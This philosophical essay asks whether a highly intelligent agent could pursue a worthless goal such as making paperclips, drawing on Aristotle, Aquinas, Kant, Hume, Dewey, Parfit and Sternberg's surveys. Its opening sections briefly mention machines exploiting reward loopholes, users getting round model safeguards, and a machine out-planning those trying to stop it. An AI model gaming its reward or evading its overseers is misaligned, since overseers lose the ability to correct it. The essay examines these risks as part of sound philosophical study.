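Heylighen's chess example suggests a reply. Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 without examining every possible game. It estimated how promising a position was from features such as which pieces remained on the board. These estimates are values in Heylighen's broad sense, but they are instrumental, because a queen matters only as a means of winning. A paperclip maximizer could likewise have thousands of rules of thumb about what deserves its attention, all of which help it make paperclips. Heylighen accepts that rules of thumb can shorten a search, but points out that they tend to be specific to one type of problem. That is a reasonable doubt about turning a chess program into a general intelligence. It doesn't show that more general rules of thumb have to come with sensible final goals, since knowing that rust ruins metal and that governments resist conquest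 is useful whatever the goal.

The enormous numbers also aren't enough to establish Heylighen's conclusion, because they show only that no agent can be sure of finding the best possible plan. Yudkowsky's definition of a paperclip maximizer doesn't require perfect calculation. To be dangerous, the machine would only have to plan better than the people trying to stop it.

Even if intelligence can only develop together with a large and varied set of values, those values might still be bad. Heylighen himself says that natural selection promotes selfishness, and he mentions the wars, coups and poisonings that people, whose knowledge and values had also evolved together, have resorted to in their struggles for power.

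Heylighen is more hopeful about large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because they learn human values from the same texts that give them their knowledge. He expects that a very intelligent one, asked to design a system that maximizes paperclip production, would plan a sensible factory, and he sees zero probability that it would suggest human flesh as a raw material. That estimate is too confident. Heylighen himself notes that users can sometimes get round the safeguards that stop a model from helping with crimes, and the model's knowledge then serves a goal that its developers tried to exclude.

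Whether an intelligent machine is likely to have a stupid goal depends partly on how it gets its goals. A passage in Hot Air's *You should be terrified of superintelligent machines* (2014) argues that an AI with a simple goal would be easier to create than one with humanlike values. A programmer can easily write code that measures how many digits of pi a computer has stored, but nobody knows how to write code that reliably measures human flourishing. This is a good argument if programmers write the goal by hand. Language models acquire their preferences from text and from people's reactions to their answers, so Heylighen's account fits them better. But he accepts that machines trained by reward sometimes exploit loopholes to raise their score without achieving what the score was meant to measure. Training could therefore also produce a machine that pursues something nobody values. His argument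 makes a superintelligence whose only goal is making paperclips seem less likely, but it doesn't show that one is impossible.

### Intelligence and the good

The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note on artificial and human intelligence, challenges the functional definition of intelligence. It says that AI researchers judge a system by whether it produces appropriate responses, regardless of how. Its main example is the Turing test, which counts a machine as intelligent if people cannot distinguish its behaviour from a human's. By contrast, the note holds that human intelligence has a purpose and involves the whole person, including the body, the emotions and relationships with others. It describes human intelligence as reflecting "an orientation toward the True and the Good", and says that in its fullest sense it includes the ability to savour what is true, good and beautiful.

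Intelligence can be oriented toward a purpose without being guaranteed to fulfill it. A blind eye is defective because eyes are for seeing, but it is still an eye. Similarly, the Vatican accepts that people can reason well or poorly without ceasing to be rational beings. A person who devoted great ingenuity to counting grains of sand would still have human intelligence, but would be neglecting much of what it is for.

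The Vatican holds that AI can perform sophisticated tasks but cannot think, and that it cannot currently replicate moral discernment. A paperclip maximizer would fit this description, since it would perform extraordinary tasks with no orientation toward the good. The Vatican is making an argument about the meaning of "intelligence", not predicting that a superintelligent machine would discover better goals, so someone could accept the whole argument and still fear such a machine.

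Defenders of the functional definition can reply that it suits their purpose of predicting what machines will do. The Vatican is concerned with how people understand themselves, and it warns that a definition of intelligence shapes how we see the relationship between human thought and technology. Someone used to calling machines intelligent might, for instance, start to defer to them about how to live. This risk is a good reason to keep a richer concept of human intelligence, but it gives no reason to expect wisdom from a machine. The Vatican also bases its account on the belief that God created human intelligence in his own image, so readers who don't share this belief would need other grounds for thinking that intelligence has a purpose.

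### If there are moral truths

Moral realists believe that some things are objectively worth pursuing, and they might argue that happiness is one of them but making paperclips is not. A superintelligence would master mathematics and physics, they could add, so it would be odd if it could not discover moral truths too. If it were rational, it would act on those truths and stop making paperclips.

People who make this argument can easily shift between claims about what words mean, what is possible and what is likely. They may grant that one can imagine a brilliant paperclip maximizer, just as one can imagine a brilliant biologist who never accepts evolution, and say only that such an agent is unlikely. That claim is open to doubt, because highly intelligent philosophers still disagree about ethics after a lifetime of reflection.

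The last step, from knowing to acting, depends on what "rational" means. If a rational agent is one that wants what is worth wanting, then a machine that knowingly makes worthless paperclips is irrational by definition, but that would not stop it from making them. If "rational" just means good at reasoning, the machine might understand that paperclips are worthless and not care. To rule that out, a realist would have to show that nobody can recognize a moral truth without being motivated to act on it. Even then, a paperclip maximizer that had never understood ethics would still be possible, unless the realist could also show that every sufficiently intelligent mind must come to understand it.

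## How does practical wisdom differ from cleverness?

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle distinguishes cleverness (*deinotes*) from practical wisdom (*phronesis*). Cleverness is the ability to find means to any goal, good or bad. Practical wisdom is excellence in deliberating about how to live well, and it involves both wanting the right things and pursuing them well. Aristotle held that a wicked person could be clever but never practically wise.

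Suppose a swindler wants to live in luxury for the rest of his life, so he sells pensioners shares in a nonexistent gold mine. He picks people with savings and no lawyer, forges a geologist's report, and rehearses an answer to every question they might ask. He leaves the country a day before the first complaint, and nobody catches him. His plan had no flaw, so if he lacks something, it isn't skill at planning.

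### Cleverness and practical wisdom

Aristotle divides the reasoning part of the soul in two. One part studies things that cannot be otherwise, such as the truths of geometry, and the other calculates about things we can change. Practical wisdom is the excellence of the calculating part, so it is a virtue of the intellect. Someone who has it deliberates well about the good life as a whole, not only about some part of it, such as health or strength. Aristotle's example is Pericles, the Athenian statesman, who could see what was good for himself and for people in general.

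Aristotle defines cleverness as the ability to achieve whatever goal we have set ourselves. It deserves praise if the goal is noble, but is "mere smartness", or cunning, if the goal is bad. Practical wisdom requires both good goals and cleverness, because someone with good goals but no idea how to achieve them would not act well.

Aristotle would call a swindler clever if he achieves the goal he sets himself. The swindler's cleverness is mere cunning because he uses it for a bad end, but he would use the same ability to run an honest pension fund.

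Aristotle makes a similar point about deliberation. He grants that a clever bad man may get what he set out to get, and will in that sense have deliberated correctly, but "he will have got for himself a great evil". For Aristotle, deliberating well without qualification means succeeding with respect to the goal of human life as a whole. He can say that even a rich and free swindler has got himself an evil because he thinks that a good human life consists in acting well. Someone who thought that a good life was simply a pleasant one would need another reason to call the swindler unwise.

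Practical wisdom also differs from a skill. A geometry teacher who makes a mistake on purpose knows more geometry than one who makes it by accident. But in conduct, Aristotle thinks, a person who goes wrong on purpose is worse than one who does so by accident. The swindler deceives people on purpose, which is evidence of both his skill and his lack of wisdom.

People with powerful intellects can lack practical wisdom for reasons other than wickedness. Aristotle observes that young men become good mathematicians but do not seem to become practically wise, because practical wisdom requires experience of particular cases. He also says that the philosophers Thales and Anaxagoras knew remarkable and difficult things but not what was to their own advantage.

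### Why good ends require good character

Reasoning about what to do starts from a premise about the goal, which Aristotle puts roughly as "since what is best is such and such". A swindler might start from the premise that a life of luxury is best. The rest of his reasoning may be valid, but it doesn't test that premise. Aristotle claims that only a good person can see the right premise, because wickedness deceives us about the starting points of action. He concludes that nobody can be practically wise without being good.

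Aristotle argues that wickedness can distort this premise and leave the rest of a person's thinking alone because pleasure and pain corrupt only some judgments. They affect what we think we should do, but not what we think about the angles of a triangle. This is because someone ruined by pleasure no longer sees the right end as a reason to act. He derives the Greek word for temperance from a phrase meaning "preserving practical wisdom". On this account, the swindler can calculate his profits perfectly and still be wrong about what they are worth, and more careful calculation wouldn't correct that mistake.

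Wisdom about goals takes more than good judgment. Aristotle distinguishes practical wisdom, which "issues commands", from understanding, which only judges. If the swindler saw that an honest life is better and chose luxury anyway, he might have some understanding, but he wouldn't be practically wise.

Good character also depends on practical wisdom. Aristotle says that children and animals can be brave or just by nature, but that without reason these qualities do harm, as a strong body without sight may stumble badly. One of the swindler's victims might be so generous by nature that she gives shares in the mine to all her friends. She has the good intentions that the swindler lacks, but she lacks judgment, which requires cleverness like his. Aristotle thinks natural virtue is related to full virtue much as cleverness is related to practical wisdom.

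### Does practical wisdom also choose the ends?

Aristotle says that virtue makes our aim right and practical wisdom makes our means right. Elsewhere he says that we do not deliberate about ends; for example, a doctor does not deliberate about whether to heal. These remarks suggest that reason only finds means, so good ends must come from somewhere else. Scholars call this view Humean, after the philosopher David Hume, and they disagree about whether Aristotle held it.

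Hämäläinen recounts in *Aristotle on the Cognition of Value* that Julius Walter and Eduard Zeller argued in the nineteenth century that Aristotle leaves the discovery of good ends to well-trained desire. They could point out that, for Aristotle, people become just by repeatedly doing just things, and that knowledge counts for little in this. Jessica Moss revived the view in *Virtue Makes the Goal Right* (2011) and later work. As Hämäläinen describes her interpretation, imagination presents an end as pleasant because we have enjoyed similar things before. Someone brought up to enjoy acting well therefore comes to want good ends without reasoning about them. Reason might do no more than label these ends "good" so that we can use them in deliberation.

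Hämäläinen defends the older view, which he traces to the second-century commentator Aspasius, that we need reason to tell which ends are good. He points out that Aristotle requires our desires to obey reason, and that full virtue must involve right reason and not merely agree with it. A man who eats moderately only because he has come to enjoy it agrees with right reason, but to be fully virtuous he must eat moderately because doing so is part of living well.

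One much-discussed sentence describes practical wisdom as the true grasp of something, but the Greek could mean either the end or the means to it. Hämäläinen prefers reading it as the means, and infers that some other faculty must supply the right idea of the end, although practical wisdom has to be aware of it. So even a defender of reason's role need not say that practical wisdom finds the end by itself.

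Piñeros Glasscock, in *Reason in Action in Aristotle*, thinks that both sides have read too much into Aristotle's remark that virtue makes the aim right. Making an aim right could mean finding it, committing to it or carrying it out properly. Giving virtue one task and practical wisdom another also does not imply that each works alone. We can say that one part of the brain regulates fear and another hunger, even though the two parts depend on each other. A few lines later, Aristotle likewise says that virtue makes our choice right, yet he also insists that no choice is right without practical wisdom.

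Piñeros Glasscock's other argument starts from a puzzle that Aristotle raises. We can be healthy without studying medicine, because we can ask a doctor. If practical wisdom only found means, a person with good ends could likewise ask a wise friend what to do, and would not need to be wise. Piñeros Glasscock answers that practical wisdom also governs how we carry out a decision, so that we act from our own knowledge of why the action is fine. This is a good reason to think practical wisdom does more than find means, but it doesn't show that we arrive at our ends by deliberating.

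A compromise is also possible, because Aristotle says we deliberate about "the things towards the end", a broader phrase than "means". A woman who wants to live well might conclude that friendship is part of living well. She has then deliberated about what her end consists of, though friendship is not a means to it.

The swindler is clever and unwise on all these interpretations. On Moss's, he learned to enjoy the wrong things, so he had only bad ends to reason from. On Hämäläinen's, he also failed to recognize through reason that luxury is not the best thing in life. Hämäläinen's interpretation better supports a broad definition of intelligence, because it makes judging ends partly the work of reason. On Moss's, a mind could reason very well and still lack good ends because nobody had trained its desires.

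### Aquinas on false prudence

The thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas called practical wisdom "prudence." In *Question 47. Prudence, considered in itself*, part of his *Summa Theologiae*, he asks whether sinners can have it. He answers that someone who arranges suitable means to an evil end has false prudence. We call such a person prudent only because he resembles a prudent one, just as we might call a man "a good robber" because he robs people efficiently.

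Aquinas also describes two kinds of imperfect prudence. Both good and wicked people can have the first, which is planning well for a real but limited good, as a merchant does in business. He thinks only wicked people have the second, which is judging rightly about life as a whole but failing to act on that judgment. Perfect prudence requires judging and acting well for the good of a whole life, and no sinner has it. But like Aristotle, Aquinas grants that sinners can have cleverness, which he describes as a natural diligence that can serve good or evil.

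In *Question 55. Vices opposed to prudence by way of resemblance*, Aquinas separates two faults that the swindler combines. "Prudence of the flesh" means treating bodily goods as life's ultimate end. Craftiness means using false or counterfeit means, whatever the end. A man who earned an honest fortune to live only for pleasure would have prudence of the flesh without craftiness. A man who sold the same worthless shares to pay for an orphanage would be crafty, and Aquinas would still condemn him, because a good end does not excuse deceit. So for Aquinas, prudence requires more than a good goal and a plan that works.

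Aquinas traces both faults mainly to covetousness. Lust, he thinks, can suppress reasoning altogether, whereas a fraudster uses his reason, but badly. He also notes that "prudence" comes from the Latin for foreseeing, which people can do for evil purposes too. Used alone, the word is praise, but with an addition such as "of the flesh" it can name a vice.

Aquinas is more explicit than Aristotle about where good ends come from. He says that natural reason, which he calls synderesis, sets the ends of the moral virtues, and prudence works out the means. He thinks we know these ends naturally, as we know the first principles of a science, but we need good character to judge them rightly, because our desires must be in order. The swindler therefore has a natural capacity to know better, but his greed keeps him from using it properly.

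### Kant on talents, skill and prudence

Kant begins *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) by claiming that only a good will is good without limitation. Understanding, wit and judgment are usually worth having, but they can become "extremely evil and harmful" if the will that uses them is bad. So can self-control, since a villain's cold-bloodedness makes him more dangerous and more abominable in our eyes. Kant would say the same of a swindler who stays calm while answering a worried pensioner's questions.

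Kant then distinguishes skill, prudence and morality. Skill is knowing how to achieve an end, whether or not the end is good, and the swindler has plenty of it. Kant says a physician's instructions for curing a patient and a poisoner's for killing a victim are in this respect "of equal worth", because each achieves its aim perfectly. He complains that parents teach their children many skills, because they cannot know what ends the children will have, but commonly neglect to correct the children's judgment about which ends are worth having.

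Kant defines prudence as skill in choosing the means to one's own greatest well-being, so unlike Aristotle and Aquinas, he allows that a wicked person can be prudent. Someone who can use other people for his own purposes, but can't combine those purposes to his lasting advantage, is "clever and sly, but on the whole imprudent". This would describe the swindler if he spent his retirement friendless and afraid of arrest. If he enjoyed his luxury to the end, he would have been prudent as well as wicked. But he could never have been certain of this in advance. Kant points out that wealth may bring worry and envy, and that only an omniscient being could know for certain what would make it happy.

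Moral commands, by contrast, apply to us whatever we want, and the swindler disobeys them. Kant identifies the will with practical reason, so in his view the swindler can act against reason without lacking any talent. A person may know that an action is good and still act on a contrary principle. Greater talent wouldn't necessarily help, since Kant thinks that even the most ordinary understanding can easily reach correct moral views.

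### Which definition does this tradition support?

Aristotle, Aquinas and Kant would all agree that the swindler could plan so well even though his goal was bad. What Aristotle calls cleverness and what Kant calls skill are close to instrumental intelligence, and both can serve bad ends. The tradition agrees with those who define intelligence narrowly that great ability at planning does not guarantee good goals.

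Those who define intelligence broadly, as everything that makes an intellect excellent, can find support in Aristotle. He counts practical wisdom as a virtue of the intellect, so the swindler lacks an intellectual excellence as well as kindness. On the broad definition, they could fairly say that the swindler's intelligence is incomplete. But Aristotle also says that cleverness can exist without practical wisdom, so they cannot use him to show that a brilliant planner must have good goals.

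None of these texts settles which abilities the modern word "intelligence" should cover. They also concern people whose ends at least look good to them. We can easily see why somebody would want luxury, and Aquinas says the end of false prudence is good in appearance. An agent that wanted only paperclips would be much stranger, and none of the three texts discusses one.

It is also unclear what practical wisdom would be for a mind very unlike ours. Aristotle ties it to the good of a particular kind of creature. He says that what is good for humans differs from what is good for fish, and reports that people call some animals practically wise because they show foresight about their own lives. He gives no method for working out what would be good for a machine, or whether anything would be. Kant claims that the moral law holds for every rational being, but a law can hold for a being that disobeys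 it, as it does for a swindler.

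## Can reason judge ends as well as means?

Aristotle held that deliberating well, in the full sense, requires good ends. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume denied that reason ranks ends at all. He wrote that it is "not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world" to a scratched finger, or to choose one's own ruin to spare a stranger the slightest unease. If Hume is right, an agent that prefers paperclips to humanity has made no error of reasoning.

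Hume's critics reply that reason can find fault with an end. Even if they are right, an agent that reasons only about means might still get things done as well as anyone, and its fault might lie in its character or tastes. To show that it is less able, a critic has to name something it would do worse.

### Hume's argument

Hume argued that reason cannot move us to act unless we already want something. He thought it had only two jobs, working out abstract relations, as in arithmetic, and learning from experience what causes what. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to know what sum will pay his debts. If he cared nothing for his debts or for anything money could buy, the total would not affect what he did. Hume inferred that reason cannot oppose a passion either, since only a contrary impulse could do that, and reason has no impulses of its own. He therefore called reason "the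 slave of the passions" and rejected the common idea that the two fight for control of us and that we are virtuous to the extent that reason wins.

Hume also argues that passions cannot be true or false. A belief is a kind of copy of something, and is false if it doesn't match the original. Anger, he says, no more refers to something else than being thirsty or more than five feet tall does. We can call a passion unreasonable only if it rests on a belief in something that doesn't exist or leads us to choose means that won't work, and even then the mistake is strictly in the belief. Someone who longs for a fruit because he thinks it delicious will stop when he learns it isn't. But a man who would let the world end to save his finger, understanding exactly what that involves, has no false belief to correct.

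This second argument needs more support. People are angry about something, such as a theft, and their anger arguably presents the theft as a wrong. A desire might likewise present its object as worth having, and be mistaken if it isn't. To resist this, Hume would have to deny that there are any truths about what is worth having, while moral realists hold that there are.

Hume has an explanation for why his view sounds absurd. He says that some passions, such as benevolence, the love of life and kindness to children, are usually so calm that we mistake them for reason. When the thought of letting the world be destroyed to spare a finger appals us, we suppose that our objection comes from reason, but Hume would say it comes from benevolence. A man without benevolence might feel no objection, however well he reasoned.

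Bostrom supports the orthogonality thesis with Hume's view that beliefs cannot motivate anyone without a desire. If Hume is right, a machine could learn everything about what is good and still not want it. But the thesis could hold even if some moral beliefs do motivate by themselves. A machine might have a standing desire for paperclips strong enough to override those beliefs, or it might become extremely intelligent without ever forming them. It might even work so differently from us that it had nothing we would recognize as a belief or a desire. Since the orthogonality thesis is only about what is possible, a critic would have to rule out all of these possibilities as well as refute Hume.

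### Horkheimer on reason as calculation

Horkheimer (1947), in *Eclipse of Reason*, described the spread of views like Hume's as a crisis. He was a philosopher and sociologist who helped found the Frankfurt School of critical social theory. He called the modern conception of reason "subjective reason" and defined it as the ability to calculate probabilities and so fit the right means to a given end. Bostrom's definition of intelligence, written 65 years later, is nearly the same.

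Horkheimer contrasts this with "objective reason", which he finds in Plato, Aristotle, the medieval scholastics and the German idealists. They believed that the world has a rational order, that human aims have a place in it, and that a life is reasonable to the extent that it fits that order. They regarded skill at finding means as only a part of reason.

On the subjective view, we can compare two aims only by asking which better serves a third. Horkheimer complains that this makes "justice is better than injustice" sound as meaningless as "red is more beautiful than blue". He imagines powerful economic groups that would find it useful to set up a dictatorship. If they had a real chance of success, then by the standard of subjective reason they would be foolish not to try, and only a danger to their own interests could make them hesitate.

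Horkheimer places the sociologist Max Weber on the subjective side too. Weber's school distinguished functional from substantial rationality, but according to Horkheimer, Weber recognized no rationality by which people could tell one end from another. If our ultimate decisions are bound to be irrational, substantial rationality can only coordinate the ends we already have. Bertrand Russell found no property like truth in ethical judgments, yet he wrote, "What is horrible I will see as horrible." Horkheimer admires this as courageous inconsistency. Hume would have seen no inconsistency, because a person can hate cruelty without thinking that the hatred is true.

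A view of reason can have frightening consequences and still be true, so anyone who wants objective reason back has to show that the rational order exists. The consequences also don't suggest that subjective reasoners are incompetent, since the plotters may plan their coup perfectly. In *End of Reason*, Horkheimer himself says this kind of reason is as indispensable in modern war as it has always been in business. But the plotters' only reasons to respect other people depend on their own advantage. Objective reason might not restrain them either, since they could understand a proof that dictatorship is wrong and still set one up.

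Horkheimer does claim in one place, though, that subjective reason loses an ability, the "power to discover and assert new kinds of content", like a razor blade sharpened too often. Perhaps people who value ideas only as tools eventually stop having new ones. If so, they have a practical reason to change their habits. A company whose researchers discover more when they follow their curiosity will make more money by letting them, and a paperclip maximizer that needed new physics would have a reason to look for it. The loss would be permanent only if nobody could cultivate curiosity for the sake of its results.

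### Dewey on what ends cost

The American philosopher John Dewey thought that reason could judge ends even without a rational order in the world to judge them by. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy* illustrates his view with a woman walking to a lake who comes to a deep ditch. The only log long enough to cross it is narrow at one end, and she has bad balance, so the lake begins to seem less attractive. Then she notices a hungry-looking bear on the far side and decides she is better off where she is. By investigating the means and consequences, she has changed her mind about the value of her end. Dewey thought it irrational to treat an end as fixed before finding out what achieving it would involve.

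Dewey distinguished prizing something, which is being drawn to it, from appraising it, which is asking whether it ought to be prized. An appraisal is a prediction that we will value the results of acting in a certain way, so we can test it by trying. Someone who loves ice cream but can't digest lactose might predict that she would enjoy a lactose-free kind just as much, then buy some and find out. *Dewey's moral philosophy* (Welchman, 2010) explains that on this view value judgments can be true or false in a pragmatic sense, although Dewey didn't conclude that there are special moral facts.

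Dewey's conception of intelligence was correspondingly broad. In "The Naturalization of Intelligence", a chapter of his Gifford Lectures, *The Quest for Certainty*, he uses the word for the operations by which we change our conditions under the guidance of ideas. He observes that physical science has transformed the life of the factory worker, who may spend hours a day as an attachment to a machine, but has brought no matching increase in intelligent understanding. People had applied the science technically, for limited results. He might have said much the same about a machine that could redesign a planet but used that ability only to make paperclips.

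A follower of Hume could reply that the walker gave up the lake because she didn't want to get hurt, and that she never questioned that desire. On this view, her reasoning only helped her satisfy her desires taken together. Dewey partly agrees. He says that judgment eventually runs up against "the brute act of holding something dear", but adds that we can appraise whatever we hold dear today on some other occasion.

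He also denies that deliberation merely adds up preferences whose strengths we already know. A man who normally wants cheap, hard-wearing suits needs one for job interviews. He may decide that style matters more than usual, because he has to make a good impression, or that durability hardly matters, because he will wear the suit once and his tastes will change along with his salary. He can't settle the question by habit, because he formed his habits for a different purpose. By the time he has bought the suit, he may care more about style than he did when he walked in.

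Such examples raise a dilemma for Dewey, which Eames sets out in *The Cognitive and the Noncognitive*. If all valuing is immediate, the theory becomes a form of subjectivism. If valuing involves inquiry at every level, everything becomes part of inquiry and the theory becomes a form of idealism. Hume could accept the subjectivist version, in which people discover by experiment what they happen to like.

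Dewey's argument applies to an agent that fixes on an end and ignores what it must give up to reach it, but that agent is a bad planner by its own standards. The paperclip maximizer takes account of what it gives up, measured in paperclips. If it planned a factory on Mars and then found that the rockets would use more steel than the factory could ever turn into clips, it would give up the factory, just as the walker gave up the lake. But the factory was only an instrumental goal, and the machine values nothing else that it could weigh against paperclips themselves. It could even treat "paperclips are worth making" as a hypothesis and test it by making some, and it would value the result every time.

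So the walker can reconsider the lake because she cares about many things, which may conflict. Dewey knew that what we care about to begin with matters. In the encyclopedia's account, he holds that the good is what people with foresight and wide sympathies desire, and that we have to appraise our own characters as well as our plans. The paperclip maximizer would have more foresight than any human but no sympathy, and better planning wouldn't give it any.

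### Vague ends

Many of our ends are too vague to plan for. A mother who wants a good education for her daughter has to decide what a good education includes before she can choose a school. Deciding this is different from finding a means, because learning to play an instrument, for example, might be part of a good education and not just a route to one. Dewey makes the related point that we don't fully conceive of an end until we understand the whole course of action that leads to it.

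An agent that could only calculate means to a precisely stated end would be stuck when its end was vague. Working out what a vague end means is a real ability, and the strictest conception of instrumental reason leaves it out. But a paperclip maximizer might need it too. If its makers haven't settled whether a clip too small to hold paper counts as a paperclip, or whether a clip still counts while it is bent out of shape, the machine has to decide.

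Being skilled at making an end precise doesn't make someone skilled at choosing one. A miser can think subtly about whether wealth means gold or land and never ask why he wants it. People who work out in detail what a goal would involve sometimes find that they don't want it after all. The mother might lose her enthusiasm when she pictures her daughter at the most demanding school in the city, because the picture reminds her that she also wants her daughter to be happy. The miser may have no competing desire that would make him reconsider.

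### Indifference to future Tuesdays

In a passage of *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that Bostrom quotes, the philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man whose preference seems irrational although he isn't mistaken about anything. The man is a hedonist who cares equally about his pleasures and pains at all future times, except that he is indifferent to those on Tuesdays. When a Tuesday arrives, he minds pain as much as anyone. But when planning ahead, he always prefers great suffering on a Tuesday to the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit calls this indifference a "bare fact", so it doesn't rest on any belief, such as a theory that pain hurts less on Tuesdays.

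Parfit considers the preference irrational. Hume could not agree, because the man has no false belief and chooses effective means. Most people will probably side with Parfit, since the man knows that the name of the day makes no difference to how a pain feels.

Bostrom takes no stand on the verdict. He replies that the man could have "impeccable instrumental rationality, and therefore great intelligence", even if he lacks some sensitivity to objective reasons that a fully rational agent would have. One might doubt that the man's instrumental rationality is impeccable, because his preferences seem to interfere with his planning. Suppose that a dentist can pull his tooth on Wednesday with an anaesthetic, leaving only a slight ache, or on Tuesday with no anaesthetic. On Monday he pays a fee to move his appointment from Wednesday to Tuesday. On Tuesday morning he cares about that day's pain again,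 so he pays another fee to move it back, and ends up two fees poorer with the appointment he started with.

A better planner with the same preferences would foresee this. On Monday he could keep his money, knowing that he would only change his mind, or he could insist on an appointment that he can't cancel. If he did the second, his intelligence, in Bostrom's sense, would save him the fees, but he would still suffer agony on Tuesday, as he had intended.

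The example is also less like the paperclip maximizer than it seems. The man may look irrational partly because his preferences on Monday conflict with his preferences on Tuesday. He also makes an arbitrary exception for Tuesday, since he cares about his own pain on every other day. The machine has neither problem, because its only goal, every day, is to make paperclips. A reader could agree with Parfit that the man is irrational and still think that the machine is merely alien.

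Bostrom's "therefore" depends on the narrow definition of intelligence. Someone who holds a broad definition can say that the man's intelligence is incomplete. Bostrom himself allows that an agent with perfect instrumental rationality might lack "some other faculty" needed for rationality proper or for fully comprehending moral facts. The man may well lack such an ability, much as a tone-deaf person can't hear that a note is flat, but he doesn't need it to get what he wants.

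A machine without this faculty usually wouldn't be worse at predicting people, because it would need to know what they believe about right and wrong and how far they act on those beliefs, but not whether the beliefs are true. If people gradually discover moral truths, however, a machine that couldn't see those truths might be slower to foresee where opinion was heading in the long run. It could still study how moral opinion had changed before.

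### Know-how and know-what

The mathematician Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, he contrasts "know-how", the knowledge of how to accomplish our purposes, with "know-what", by which we also determine what our purposes are to be. He thought that Americans had plenty of know-how and very little know-what. His example is a prominent engineer who bought an expensive player-piano. Within a week or two it was clear that he had no particular interest in the music and was fascinated by the mechanism. Wiener calls this attitude estimable in a second-year high-school student, and leaves readers to decide how estimable it is in someone on whom the country's cultural future depends.

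The engineer may be ignorant of something, as the word "know-what" suggests, or he may know that pianos are for music and not much care. The story fits both readings equally well, and nobody would think him a worse engineer in either case.

Wiener applies the contrast to machines that make decisions. He compares a machine that cannot learn to the monkey's paw in W. W. Jacobs's story, which grants wishes literally. A father wishes for a sum of money and receives exactly that sum as consolation for his son's death at the factory. Wiener compares a machine that can learn to the djinnee in the bottle, because nothing obliges it to make decisions that we would have made or could accept. He therefore doesn't expect learning to supply know-what. He warns that a chess machine that could learn but did not have the rules of chess built in as fixed constraints might turn without notice into a machine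 doing a totally different task.

Wiener also separates intelligence from performance in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*. He writes that machines can surpass people at a task without surpassing human intelligence in any way. They may work so fast that we understand what they are doing too late for our criticism to prevent a disaster.

Wiener wanted people to keep responsibility for choosing purposes, and he did not think avoiding computers would be enough, because he also counted armies, corporations and large laboratories as machines when they use people as cogs. A corporation might pursue an end that none of its employees would defend, even if each of them has sensible aims.

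## Do ordinary speakers count wisdom as part of intelligence?

Someone who says that a paperclip maximizer cannot be intelligent "by definition" is partly making a claim about how people use the word. Philosophers can choose their own definitions, as Bostrom did, but a word's ordinary meaning depends on how English speakers generally use it. Psychologists have asked people to describe intelligent and wise people. The results suggest that speakers expect intelligence and wisdom to go together, which is weaker than counting wisdom as part of intelligence.

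### Describing intelligent and wise people

*People's Conceptions of Intelligence* (Sternberg, 1980) describes how Sternberg and his colleagues asked people in a college library, a supermarket and a railway station to list typical behaviours. Laypeople and experts on intelligence then rated how well such behaviours fitted an ideally intelligent person. *Implicit Theories of Intelligence, Creativity, and Wisdom* (Sternberg, 1985) summarizes the result, which the team had published in a journal in 1981. Laypeople's ratings fell into three groups, which Sternberg labels practical problem-solving, verbal ability and social competence, and the experts' ratings fell into similar groups. Social competence included accepting others for what they are and admitting mistakes.

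So ordinary speakers do not use the narrow definition of intelligence. They include social competence, but that is different from wisdom about goals. A man who spends his life counting grains of sand can still accept others for what they are and admit his mistakes.

For his 1985 study, Sternberg asked professors of art, business, philosophy and physics to list what an ideally intelligent, creative or wise person in their field would do. He asked 17 New Haven residents to do the same for people in general. In the main survey, 285 professors and 30 residents rated each behaviour from 1 to 9 for how typical it was of each ideal. The table shows the correlation between the ratings for two ideals, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means the ratings were unrelated.

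| Group | Intelligence and wisdom | Intelligence and creativity | Creativity and wisdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Art professors | .78 | .55 | .48 |
| Business professors | .51 | .29 | −.24 |
| Philosophy professors | .42 | .56 | .37 |
| Physics professors | .68 | .64 | .14 |
| Laypeople | .75 | .33 | .27 |

These correlations show that laypeople describe the two ideals in similar ways. They don't show whether clever people are in fact wise, because they compare descriptions, not abilities.

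The philosophers saw the least overlap between intelligence and wisdom, and only they put intelligence closer to creativity than to wisdom. They associated intelligence with following complex arguments and finding subtle mistakes in them, and wisdom with balanced judgment, a sense of justice and a concern with larger purposes. If philosophers separate the two more sharply than other people, that might help explain why Bostrom's definition seems natural to some of them and odd to many of their readers. But Sternberg warns that the professions can't be compared directly, because each rated its own list of behaviours. Fewer than half of the professors he wrote to replied.

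In another experiment, 40 Yale students sorted the 40 behaviours that laypeople had found most typical of each ideal, grouping those they would expect to find in the same person. The lists for intelligence and wisdom overlap most in reasoning. Both include having a logical mind, solving problems well and applying knowledge. The intelligence list also includes being motivated by goals, and seeing attainable goals and accomplishing them, but nothing Sternberg reports from it concerns whether the goals are worth attaining. The wisdom list comes closer to this, since it includes being fair, showing concern for others, and offering solutions "on the side of right and truth". Most of what bears on the choice of goals therefore belongs to the students' ideal of wisdom.

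The study's highest correlation between intelligence and wisdom was .94. It comes from 40 adults who read 54 invented letters of recommendation, each made up of four to six of the behaviours, and rated how intelligent, creative and wise each person was. This figure may overstate the support for a broad definition, because letters of recommendation mostly praise people. One letter describes Gerald, who grasps complex situations and has good problem-solving ability. A reader who likes the sound of Gerald may rate him highly on everything. The letters would be a better test if some had described a brilliant person with a terrible goal.

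### A part or a companion?

People can expect two things to go together without thinking that one is part of the other. Most of us expect a lawyer to dress well, but we still count a scruffy lawyer as a lawyer. A researcher could find out which relation speakers have in mind by describing someone who has one quality but lacks the other, such as a swindler with a flawless plan for achieving a worthless aim, and asking whether he is intelligent. Sternberg's experiments didn't include this question.

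Ordinary speakers don't seem to treat wisdom as a strict requirement for intelligence. They can say "She is highly intelligent but not at all wise" without contradicting themselves, as they would if they said "He is a bachelor but he has a wife". They also talk about evil geniuses without feeling that they have misused the word "genius".

A defender of the broad definition could answer that "intelligent" has no strict requirements. Sternberg favours the psychologist Ulric Neisser's view that we call people intelligent to the extent that they resemble an ideal we have in mind. Such a concept allows exceptions, just as a penguin is a bird even though birds typically fly. Wisdom could likewise be part of the ideal of intelligence, so that someone who lacked it would be a poorer example but could still be intelligent.

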